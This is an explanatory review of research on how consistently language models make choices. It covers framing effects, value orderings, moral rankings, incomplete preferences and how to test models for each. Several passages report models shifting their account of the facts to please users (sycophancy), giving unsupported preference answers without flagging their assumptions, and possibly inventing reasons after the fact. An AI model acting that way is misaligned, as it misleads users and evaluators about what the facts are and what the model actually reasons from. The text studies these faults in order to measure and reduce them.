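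The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the user mentioned success to "no" when the user mentioned failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

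Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models, answers differed 7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 34% of the time when it changed.

A user who writes about failure may be reluctant to invest. The prompt contains no other evidence of their attitude to risk, so a model could reasonably infer that they would rather keep their savings. But the models also rated the same decisions as riskier under loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The user's reluctance doesn't make the startup riskier, though it might be evidence of risk if the user knows something worrying about the business, such as how much they could lose. Without such a reason, the model's risk rating shouldn't change with the wording.

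A user's wording can reveal both facts and hopes. If someone mentions mortality because their doctor seemed worried, that is evidence about the treatment and may rightly change a model's estimate. If the person has already decided to have the treatment and wants reassurance, the model might help them prepare for it instead of arguing about alternatives, but it should still give them the same survival rate it would give if they were undecided.

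Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of making the advice more consistent. When they replaced both wordings with one sentence that gave both probabilities, the answers differed in only 6.7% of cases. But this made the two prompts identical, so the remaining differences measure how much a model varies when it answers the same prompt twice. Their other method, which is more informative, kept the original wordings but told the models to work out both probabilities and disregard the positive or negative phrasing. The answers still changed in 22.8% of cases, down from 34.2%. That is a fault even if the phrasing contained a useful clue, because the models had instructions not to use it.

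Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its account of the facts to please a user. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) includes a prompt that shows how this differs from tact. Someone who knows about baking has tasted a friend's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars. The friend asks how it tasted, and the model must choose what the taster should say. The friend's feelings are a reason to choose a gentle remark, but they don't change the rating.

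A model may agree with a leading question for reasons other than sycophancy. Kim and colleagues describe sycophancy as a response to social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion or emotional tone. Benchmarks published in 2025 by Fanous and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, for example, apply pressure after the model has answered. The framing effect in the legal stories might instead arise because the model accepts an assumption built into the question.

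A model might answer yes to "Is this a consumer question?" either to please the user or because it accepts the answer the question suggests. Experimenters could separate these explanations by having the user suggest one answer while hoping for the other, as in "I'm afraid this is a consumer question. Is it?" A model answering to please the user would lean towards no, and one accepting the suggestion would lean towards yes.

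Some models seem able to apply a fixed rule without letting a user's situation change the result. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories changed the decisions o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 made when applying rules. The average change was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.3 to 6.5), so the stories had no clear effect, though the test couldn't rule out a moderate one. The result is also weak evidence of what these models would do if a user kept objecting to the answer.

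### Do models infer anything from a speaker's words?

A framing effect can be a sound inference only if the model draws the inference. No one seems to have asked language models, in a published experiment, what they conclude about the usual survival rate or a doctor's opinion from the choice between "survival" and "mortality". The closest evidence is about other word choices.

Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge a speaker who said that a bicycle had cost either "$500" or "about $500". The speaker was talking either to an insurance agent or to a friend casually thinking of buying a bicycle. In an earlier experiment, 371 people had considered the speaker who said "$500" more competent, especially when talking to the insurance agent. All three models reproduced this pattern and the direction of every other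 significant effect in the human data.

The models were worse at judging how much to conclude. Gemini's effects were often more than twice as large as people's. Telling the models to consider what the speaker might know and want brought Claude and Gemini closer to the human results, but didn't help GPT-4o-mini. So these models can draw conclusions about a speaker from small differences in wording, but their conclusions are sometimes too strong. However, "$500" and "about $500" differ in meaning, so the experiment doesn't show what the models infer from logically equivalent frames.

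*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may have knowledge about speakers that they don't fully apply. The researchers asked models how likely a person would be to make various remarks about a price, given its true amount and what the person wanted to convey. They used these estimates to calculate what a listener should conclude, and the results matched human judgments better than the models' direct answers did.

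### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning clearly reduces models' errors in arithmetic. When Shafiei and colleagues let models reason this way in ordinary prose, most of the directional error rates fell below 30%. The cue words still affected the answers, but much less.

The evidence is harder to interpret for choices without a right answer. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the share choosing B differed by 76 points between the two versions in trials without visible reasoning, and by 25 points in trials with it. Different models may have produced the two groups of trials, so reasoning may not have caused the smaller difference. Even if it did, that isn't necessarily an improvement, because responding to the wording could have been sensible.

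Longer thinking can also make a model ignore what a speaker implies. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. They varied only how much each model thought before answering. In 30 of 40 open reasoning models, more thinking produced more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 was 21 percentage points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" at high effort than at minimal effort.

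After 128 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B was 37 points more likely to infer "not all" than without thinking, but after 1,024 tokens it was 22 points less likely. Its reasoning seems to have raised the ordinary reading early on and then ruled it out.

If thinking makes a model respond less to the word "survival", the model may have corrected an error, or it may have stopped using a clue. The results of Kou and colleagues don't settle which is more likely. With more thinking, DeepSeek-V4 became less literal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more or less literal depending on the format of the question. Several models also became better at inferences that depend on context, such as understanding an indirect answer. If number words work like "some", a model that thinks more literally might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which could increase the framing effect in the disease problem.

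Most of these findings concern older or smaller models. The newest models tested on gain and loss wording include GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests with fixed answers used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, or open models with at most 70 billion parameters. None of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models in December 2026. These models would probably get nearly all of the simple sums right, so a new test would need harder problems whose answers are just as certain.

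### An experiment to separate inference from error

Experimenters could distinguish inference from error by varying what a model can infer from the wording. Suppose a patient asks a model whether to replace a standard treatment with a new one. Half the prompts give the new treatment's five-year survival rate, and the other half give the corresponding mortality rate. The model can recommend either treatment or answer that neither is clearly better. In a separate conversation, it reads the same prompt and estimates the standard treatment's survival rate and the doctor's opinion of the new one.

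The experimenters would then change the speaker and the background facts. The table shows how the wording should affect the model's recommendation under each explanation.

| What the model learns | Sound inference | Unranked options | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent doctor chose the words, and the standard treatment's survival rate is missing | Changes, along with the estimates | May change | May change |
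| The maker's salesperson mentions survival, or a competitor's salesperson mentions mortality | Changes little or not at all | May change | May change |
| A computer picked the words at random | Doesn't change | May change | May change |
| Both of the new treatment's figures, the standard treatment's rate and the doctor's opinion, with each treatment better in one respect | Doesn't change | May change | May change |
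| The same facts, with the new treatment better in every respect | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | May change |

In the last two rows, the prompt would contain all the facts, but its final question would still mention either survival or mortality. This would leave a difference in wording to test, which Zhang and colleagues' combined sentence did not.

Researchers have already tried changing the speaker in an experiment with people. Listeners who hear "the tall cup" usually expect a shorter cup nearby, because otherwise the speaker would have no reason to mention its height. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an ordinary speaker, from whom listeners drew this kind of inference, with one they believed to have a language impairment, who also mislabelled objects and added needless details. The results suggest that listeners stop drawing the inference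 when they doubt that the speaker chose a word for a reason.

Telling a model that a computer picked the words could change its answer just by drawing attention to the wording. A control group of prompts should therefore mention a random choice that doesn't matter, such as the time of the patient's appointment. The experimenters should also repeat every prompt, to measure how much the answers ordinarily vary, and run the same models with and without reasoning. If reasoning removes the effect of the wording only when a computer picked it, the model has probably corrected an error. If reasoning also removes the effect when an independent doctor chose the words, the model may be ignoring evidence.

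Researchers could also check the size of each response to wording by asking the model how often doctors mention survival when a new treatment beats the standard one, and how often they do when it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then gives the change in belief that the model's estimates justify.

Several explanations may be partly right. Suppose the wording changes 30% of a model's recommendations when a doctor chose it, but 10% when a computer chose it at random. Most of the effect then probably depends on the model's belief that someone chose the words for a reason. The remaining 10% might be error, or the model might be choosing freely because it has no preference between the treatments. The model's estimates can help to separate the two. If randomly chosen wording changes its estimate of the standard treatment's survival rate, a lack of preference between treatments can't justify that change.

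## Whether language models have a stable ordering of values

If a model answered each question afresh, with no ranking behind its answers, it would have no preferences for a change of wording to reverse, and evaluators would have none to check for consistency. Several research teams have therefore tested whether a model's answers fit a single ordering, and whether that ordering holds when the researchers improve an option or swap the order of two options.

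### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues make the boldest claim for a stable ordering. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, then fitted a utility to each outcome. The more capable the model, the more its answers looked like those of an agent with a single ranking. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

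The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which it must equal under expected-utility theory. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

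Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility a model assigned to N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. If both its forced choices and its denial expressed preferences, the model would violate procedure invariance. But the exchange rate means little unless the forced choices reflect a stable ordering.

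### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes proves much. They tested whether a model's ordering extends to improved and worsened versions of the same outcomes, since a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from the earlier list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original outcome in the middle. The example in their instructions is a generator that ranges from poor to excellent quality. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders after GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. Each model then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the step listed first in half of the trials.

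Each pairing of a ladder with a statement produces a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, showing how often the model chose that step over the statement. A curve counts as strictly monotonic if it never falls from one step to the next, even if it sometimes stays level.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
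| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 less often than step 4, although step 5 is better and the rival statement was the same. The 100 ladders and 30 statements gave 3,000 curves for each model.

| Model | Curves passing without reasoning | Curves passing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
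| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 points. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Coherence did not grow with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning.

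When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare the steps of a ladder directly, the models picked the higher step as the better one 97% of the time on average. So if a model truly favours step 4 over some statement, and that statement over step 5, these preferences form a cycle with its direct choice of step 5 over step 4.

### How many curves noise would fail

One stray answer can be enough to fail a curve. Suppose a model's true chances of choosing each of the seven steps match the passing curve above. If an experimenter estimated each chance from 20 independent trials, the observed win rates would dip somewhere in about 60% of curves, so a perfectly coherent model would fail more often than it passed.

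Even a model with firm preferences can fail this test. Suppose a model favours the ladder statement at all seven steps but gives the wrong letter by accident in 1% of trials. It would fail about 69% of the time, because any slip after the first step is likely to produce a dip. If it slipped in only 0.1% of trials, it would still fail about 11% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so repeated trials should mostly agree. They report that win rates were usually close to 0% or 100%. This makes the 60% figure too pessimistic for their experiment, but the calculation with accidental slips shows that even a little variation can produce failures. They describe a resampling check that would separate noise from real reversals but don't report its results, so the failure rates are best treated as rough upper limits on how often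 the models truly reverse themselves.

A high pass rate can also mislead, because a model that rejects all seven steps every time produces a level curve and passes. Rejecting every step may be sensible if the rival statement is far better than anything on the ladder, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves but showed a statistically significant upward trend on only 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without clear evidence that a better step made any difference.

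The study's softer measures give a more favourable picture:

- **Closeness to a steady trend.** The researchers fitted each curve with the nearest one that never changes direction. On average this explained 93% of the variation. The measure accepts falling curves as well as rising ones, so a model that consistently preferred worse outcomes could score well.
- **Upward trend.** A statistical test found a significant rise in 77% of curves. It treats the 20 trials as separate pieces of evidence, which overstates the certainty when repeated trials are nearly identical.
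- **Prediction.** The researchers used the step number and the rival statement to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the prediction favoured the winner 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the step numbers.

The models clearly respond to how good an outcome is, but it is less certain that they respond reliably to a single step. The study also gives little support to the idea that incoherence is concentrated in contested values. Without reasoning, the models passed on 40% of curves about religion and 68% of those about life and species, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder.

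### Ranking moral violations

Moral values are a harder case, because they have no common unit. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rank violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation was a one-sentence story, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, or an American ambassador in Britain joking about the stupidity of Americans. The model had to choose which of two violations was morally worse.

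Seven violations make 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of stories, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. Testing five models this way gave 60 complete sets of choices. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers took the probability of each answer from the first token.

A probability of 70% could come from one ranking that the model applies unreliably or from several rankings that it switches between, so Wasson and colleagues tested each set in three ways.

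| Test | What it requires | Sets passing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation favoured at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation favoured at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | Probabilities that could come from drawing one of several rankings at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

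The random-utility test is less obvious than the others. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of judging x worse than y, it follows that

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

Under the random-utility test, a model that always judges x worse than y and y worse than z must also always judge x worse than z. If it judges x worse than z only 50% of the time, it fails this test but passes the weak one. Probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40% for the same three pairs fail the weak test but pass the random-utility test. With seven principles there are further conditions, so the researchers checked directly whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce all 21 probabilities.

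Sixty percent of the sets passed the weak-utility test, meaning that the answers formed a ranking. If coin tosses settled all 21 pairs in a set, the chance of passing would be only 0.24%. The answers therefore have a good deal of structure, but the models seldom apply a ranking firmly. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the weak test and 6 passing the high-certainty test. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test on 9 sets and the high-certainty test on none.

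### What changed with the order of the options

The most damaging result is that the order of the two stories in a pair often affected the outcome. Each of the five models received six groups of stories, and in 26 of these 30 cases, reversing the pairs changed either the ranking or the set of violations that formed cycles. In 8 cases, it changed whether the model passed the weak test.

These changes vary greatly in size. In the most severe group, GPT-5.2 swapped sanctity and authority, which were next to each other in its ranking. A near-tie could easily produce such a swap. In Grok's fourth group, physical care fell from first place to second-last and emotional care rose from sixth to first. The stories were the same, so the order of presentation must have caused most of this change.

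An order effect can even produce a perfect ranking. Suppose an experimenter lists the principles in a fixed sequence and, in each pair, presents the earlier one first. A model that always picks the first story will rank the principles in that sequence, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Passing a transitivity test in one order therefore doesn't prove that the model responded to the moral content.

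Some cycles remained when the order of the stories was reversed. In the second group, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each produced one among the same three stories: a staff member talking loudly during the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general declaring that he would never buy an American product. A habit of picking the first story can't explain these cycles, although near-ties might.

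### A ranking that appears only after averaging

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before they look for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random-utility tests. Those four ranked the values almost identically, with physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do.

Averaging can be misleading. None of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 sets passed the random-utility test, but their average did. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. The exception is GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth group, so Wasson and colleagues' statement that there were no matches is slightly too strong.

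Two cycles can average into a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | x judged worse than y | y judged worse than z | x judged worse than z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 90% | 90% | 30% | None, because x beats y, y beats z and z beats x |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 90% | None, because y beats x, x beats z and z beats y |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | x, then y, then z |

If every set of choices passes the random-utility test, their average also passes, because it comes from a larger mixture of the same rankings. But the average can also pass when the individual sets fail. This problem affects the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, since they pooled both orders of the options before counting, and some cycles within one order may have cancelled out.

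Averaging a model's preferences over both orders of the options is legitimate when the average predicts what the model does in particular cases. If the model adds a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first, averaging removes the bonus and leaves the preference. An experiment on investment choices suggests this can work.

### Why money produces more order

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports tests of twelve models that chose between portfolios without reasoning. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. After the researchers corrected for this by combining results from both orders, every model favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk in every test. Transitivity scores ranged from 86% to 100%. For the seven open models, a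 simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the strength of preference.

The same models did badly on independence of irrelevant alternatives, a stricter test than menu independence as defined here. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measured whether the odds between the original two changed. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score, 0.122 out of 1. In a single comparison, that score would mean the odds had shifted by a factor of about 15. The rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of preference wasn't, which matters mostly when two options are close. A 15-fold shift could reverse a preference when the odds were 2 to 1, but at 1,000 to 1 the model would still make the same choice almost every time.

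Tak and colleagues tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models met these requirements more consistently when they reasoned first. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The models in the portfolio study, however, avoided dominated portfolios and made highly transitive choices without reasoning.

Arithmetic may explain much of the order in both studies. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger than the payment. A model that calculates average payoffs will have transitive preferences about money even if it has no settled view about loyalty or fairness. No similar calculation exists for comparing a cruel remark with an act of disloyalty.

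Tak and colleagues also found that an ordering can be coherent without being stable. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when prompted to feel fear, but when prompted to feel anger, it gambled even where the average payoff was lower than the sure payment. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under such prompts. A utility function fitted under one prompt may therefore describe the model's behaviour well there but not in the next conversation.

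### What forced choice hides

The portfolio study reports near-perfect completeness for most models, but it scores a model as complete if the model answers with one of the labels offered. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Neither measure can detect a missing preference.

When a model doesn't rank two options, the preference we measure depends on how it picks an answer. The pair looks like a tie if the model picks at random, but like a firm preference if it follows a fixed rule for breaking deadlocks. A good enough rule will make the whole set of answers complete and transitive.

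In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) found models using such a rule. They gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, tacos and soup. They should prefer pizza and tacos to sushi and soup, because they prefer pizza to sushi and tacos to soup. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they prefer pizza and soup to sushi and tacos.

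All four models answered correctly when one bundle was better item by item. When neither was, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B never answered in the main test that they couldn't decide, and GPT-5.2 did so 17% of the time. They nearly always chose the bundle containing the person's favourite item, even when it had only that item and the other bundle had 20. Their answers seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

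Ranking bundles by their best item produces a complete and transitive ordering, so a forced-choice test would score these answers as fully coherent even though the person might have no such ordering. The experiment shows that orderly answers can come from a rule the model supplied. It doesn't show how models answer questions about their own values, because they were describing someone else's preferences.

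The statistical method can also conceal a gap in a model's ranking. Suppose a model always prefers A+ to A, where A+ is a slight improvement, but doesn't rank either against B and picks at random when B is one of the options. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can fit these choices by giving B a very large variance. With means of 0 for A, 1 for A+ and 0.5 for B, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 5, it predicts that the model will choose A+ over A 99% of the time, A+ over B 54% of the time and A over B 46% of the time. These predictions are close to the model's actual choices, so the method would count the preferences as coherent, even though B has no definite place in the ranking.

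Letting models decline to choose helps, but it introduces its own errors. The models Mahajan and colleagues tested often declined when they could. But when Wasson and colleagues used forced-choice prompts, Gemini gave words like "Both" or "Neither" a probability of at most 0.074%. The prompt format evidently has a large effect on whether a model reports a gap in its ordering.

Hosseini and colleagues found that giving models an explicit option to abstain can also lead them to abstain when they shouldn't. They gave models a list of someone's pairwise preferences and asked about two items that the list didn't connect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly abstained at most 13% of the time when it answered freely, and every time when the choices included "not enough information". But when a long chain of preferences did connect the items, adding that option reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33%. A model's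 abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of how incomplete its preferences are.

### Which failures are faults

An agent with incomplete preferences can consistently make choices that the value-ladder and moral-ranking studies count as failures. It may pick step 4 of a ladder over an unrelated statement, and that statement over the slightly better step 5, because a small improvement needn't make two unranked options comparable. If it has no ranking among three moral violations, its answers may also form a cycle when it is forced to choose between them. The table separates such results from those that any position must count as faults.

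| Result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the lower of two steps on a ladder, or a portfolio with less return and more risk | Fault | The other option was better by the model's own standard |
| Reporting a preference that doesn't follow from the information, when the model could have said so | Fault | The report has no basis, whatever anyone's values are |
| Calling one violation worse in one order and the other worse in the reversed order, when "neither" was available | Fault | The two judgments contradict each other, and the order gave no reason to change |
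| The same reversal when the model had to pick one | Possibly unranked | The order may have decided between options the model didn't rank |
| A cycle, or a dip between neighbouring steps of a ladder, in forced answers | Possibly unranked | The answers may be arbitrary picks, or noise |
| Different rankings for different groups of stories | No fault shown | The stories differ in content and severity |

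If a model's values are incomplete, each of these picks is defensible on its own, but together they can add up to a loss, as with the laptops bought for two employees. This can happen if the model picks step 4 over an unrelated outcome and then picks that outcome over step 5 for the same user. A developer who accepts gaps in a model's values should still object to that combination.

Some faults count as faults even if a model's preferences are incomplete, and these were rare in the most direct tests. None of the twelve models in the portfolio study favoured a dominated portfolio, and GPT-5.4 picked the lower step of a ladder about 1% of the time. The clearest failures were the unsupported answers about other people's preferences.

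The moral rankings also suggest that some values have a more settled place than others. In the 36 sets that passed the weak test, physical care ranked first or second 28 times, while authority and loyalty filled the last two places 20 times. Sanctity ranked anywhere from first to last. This pattern would fit a partial ordering, with firm judgments at the extremes and gaps in the middle. But people rated the physical-care stories as more severe than the loyalty stories in every group, so the models may have been ranking the acts by severity rather than by the principle each one violated.

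## Which requirements to impose, and how to test and train for them

A developer can demand consistency from a model without assuming that the model ranks every option. Some requirements hold whatever the model values, while others apply only when the model has nothing to infer from the prompt's wording. For each requirement, the developer needs to know why violating it is a fault, how to test for violations, and which results count as evidence of one.

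### Requirements that always apply

An option's letter and its place in a randomly ordered list should never affect the answer, because neither contains information about the option. If the model calls one job applicant better in one order and the other better in the reverse order, at least one verdict is wrong. An evaluator can present every pair in both orders, swap the labels and allow the reply "neither". The evaluator should also report how often the model picks the same letter or position after a swap, since averages can hide this pattern.

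A reversal in a forced pick proves less than a reversal in a verdict, because the model may not rank the two applicants at all. But their order is still a bad basis for choosing between them. A hiring system that always took the first of two unranked applicants would favour people called Adams whenever the list was alphabetical. A random draw avoids this with no downside, so a developer can forbid position effects in picks as well as in verdicts.

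A model should also never choose a dominated option. The evaluator can offer two loans that differ only in their fees, then make the comparison harder, for instance by splitting one decision into two as Tversky and Kahneman did. The model fails if it takes the worse option more often than it picks the wrong letter on trivial multiple-choice questions. The evaluator has to list everything that matters, because a more expensive loan from a more trustworthy bank isn't dominated.

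Strict preferences shouldn't form a cycle, because an agent with cyclic preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. When a model is forced to choose, though, its answers may form a cycle by accident or because it doesn't rank the options. An evaluator who finds a cycle should therefore repeat the questions with "no preference" allowed, check that each option means the same thing in every comparison, and test whether the model still chooses the option it preferred in each pair after that option is made slightly worse. If the cycle persists, the model fails the requirement.

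Finally, a model shouldn't like an option less for having more of a good feature. If it prefers a generator to some rival, it shouldn't prefer the rival to a more reliable version of the same generator. The simplest test is to have the model compare the two versions directly. If the test compares each version with the rival instead, the model fails only if it states both preferences, because its picks may be arbitrary when it is forced to choose. More of the feature must also be better over the whole range tested, which rules out the dose of a drug, for example.

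### Requirements that depend on what the model knows

Description invariance, procedure invariance and menu independence apply only when the wording, the method of asking and the menu give the model no relevant information. An evaluator can test for them by first running ordinary prompts, then adding to those prompts the facts the model might have been inferring.

| Requirement | What the evaluator changes | Facts to state in the second run |
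|---|---|---|
| Description invariance | Whether the question mentions survival or mortality | Both rates, the usual rate and the doctor's opinion |
| Procedure invariance | Whether the model chooses between two applicants or sets a salary for each | Typical experience and pay in the field |
| Menu independence | Whether the menu includes a clearly worse camera | The range of cameras on the market and what most buyers need |

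A difference in the first run may come from a sound inference. In the second run, it should shrink to the amount answers vary when nothing has changed. If the evaluator runs each version 200 times and the answers split about evenly, chance will often produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

A larger gap is a failure if the question has a right answer, if one option is better in every respect, or if the model states opposite preferences. If the model only picks an option, and would have answered "no preference" if allowed, the wording may just have determined which one it picked. Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by using cases where they know which option is better. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone who knows the better option can judge whether a choice was good, not just whether it was consistent.

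### Leaving options unranked

Completeness shouldn't be a requirement. A model may say that it has no preference between two options, as long as its arbitrary choices don't combine into a dominated result. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using a test from economics that can detect such combinations.

| Day | Prices | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
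| Monday | Apples $1, pears $2 | 2 apples and 4 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | Apples $2, pears $1 | 4 apples and 2 pears | $8 |

On each day the assistant could have bought the other day's basket for $2 less. Its choices therefore violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition that choices from budgets must meet to fit a single utility function. If the household has no settled view about apples and pears, either purchase is defensible alone. But the assistant could have bought the two baskets on the opposite days and spent the spare $4 on two more apples and two more pears, leaving the household with eight of each instead of six.

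Andrews measures the violation by how far the budgets must shrink before the conflict disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their size, which gives a penalty of 0.2. The purchases have to be for the same household, because two households with different tastes could each be happy with their basket. Andrews therefore recommends testing a model within one fixed role at a time.

A model can also say "no preference" too often. If one option is better in every respect, or the user's stated priorities determine which is better, declining to rank the options is a failure. Any test that allows this reply should include such cases.

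### The independence axiom

McKenzie and colleagues find independence, like transitivity, more compelling than completeness, though they acknowledge that some researchers reject it. Explaining the axiom doesn't seem to settle the disagreement. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which arguments for and against it had little effect on people's views.

The best argument for the axiom is Gustafsson's money pump, but a system that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it never pays the exploiter. Its owner then loses nothing, and it isn't clear what else has gone wrong.

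There is also a positive reason not to impose full expected-utility theory. Andrews notes that its version for unknown probabilities rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Suppose large trials show that one drug works for 50% of patients, while small trials of another suggest a rate anywhere between 20% and 80%. A cautious agent may prefer to bet on the first drug, whether the bet is that the drug will work or that it will fail. No single probability of the second drug working fits both preferences, since it would have to be both below and above 50%. Yet preparing for the worst case seems reasonable when so little is known.

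The axiom is a better guide when one owner pools the results of many small decisions. For example, an owner might face 1,000 independent choices between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Always taking the sure amount earns $30,000. Always gambling earns $36,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $570, so it is almost certain to earn more. A trading system that repeatedly gave up expected profit for certainty would therefore serve its owner badly.

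This reasoning doesn't apply to 1,000 patients, because one patient's good luck doesn't compensate another. The independence axiom is therefore a sensible default for pooled money, but not a general requirement. Developers should instead require that the system never follow a plan if another available plan would leave it better off however chance turns out.

### Value judgments

When a moral question has two relevant descriptions, the model should consider both before answering, and its verdict shouldn't depend on which one it saw first. If it judges two similar cases differently, it should name a relevant difference between them.

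When a model justifies different verdicts by naming a difference between the cases, it may have invented that reason afterwards, so the explanation alone isn't enough. Wasson and colleagues describe Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, giving them in response to the relevant moral considerations. An evaluator can look for competence by changing the feature that the model named. Suppose a model condemns one manager for dismissing 40 people but excuses another, and explains that only the first had promised there would be no dismissals. If adding the promise to the second case doesn't change the verdict, the promise probably wasn't the reason. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar check on whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer.

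Having a model consider the opposite wording can make its answers depend less on how a question is framed. Lim and colleagues had models answer a question, consider a version framed the other way, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their own. On questions about social stereotypes, this reduced the average gap in bias between positive and negative wording by 92%, and overall bias by 93%. Some existing methods had reduced overall bias without closing the gap. But the correct answer to these questions was always "Unknown", so a model that had only become more cautious would also have improved. A better test would include questions where the facts support a definite answer.

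### One model advising many people

Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes might consult a model separately. If their wishes don't settle which of two treatments is better, the model could suggest surgery to one and radiation to the other because they phrased their questions differently. Neither would have received worse advice, but both could reasonably ask why the advice differed.

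The objection is stronger when a system hands out benefits. Suppose any award between $4,000 and $6,000 is defensible for an injury. A claims system gives $6,000 to people who write that they can't work two days in five, and $4,000 to people who write that they can work three days in five. Each award is defensible, but the system treats identical claims unequally. It is also less fair than a lottery, because phrasing probably varies with education and first language.

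A developer can prevent this with a fixed rule, such as always awarding the midpoint, or with an open random draw. For personal advice, explaining the options and letting the user choose is usually better, because differences then come from users' own values. A fixed rule for advice would push everyone towards the same option, and if the rule was bad, nobody would find out how the alternative turned out.

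The simulations in *Choices Without Preferences* suggest a partial remedy for a model that can't see its past decisions. Agents that followed precedents coped better with forgetting if they kept what they had when no precedent applied, rather than choosing at random. A claims system could consult a shared record of past decisions and use a fixed default when the record has nothing relevant.

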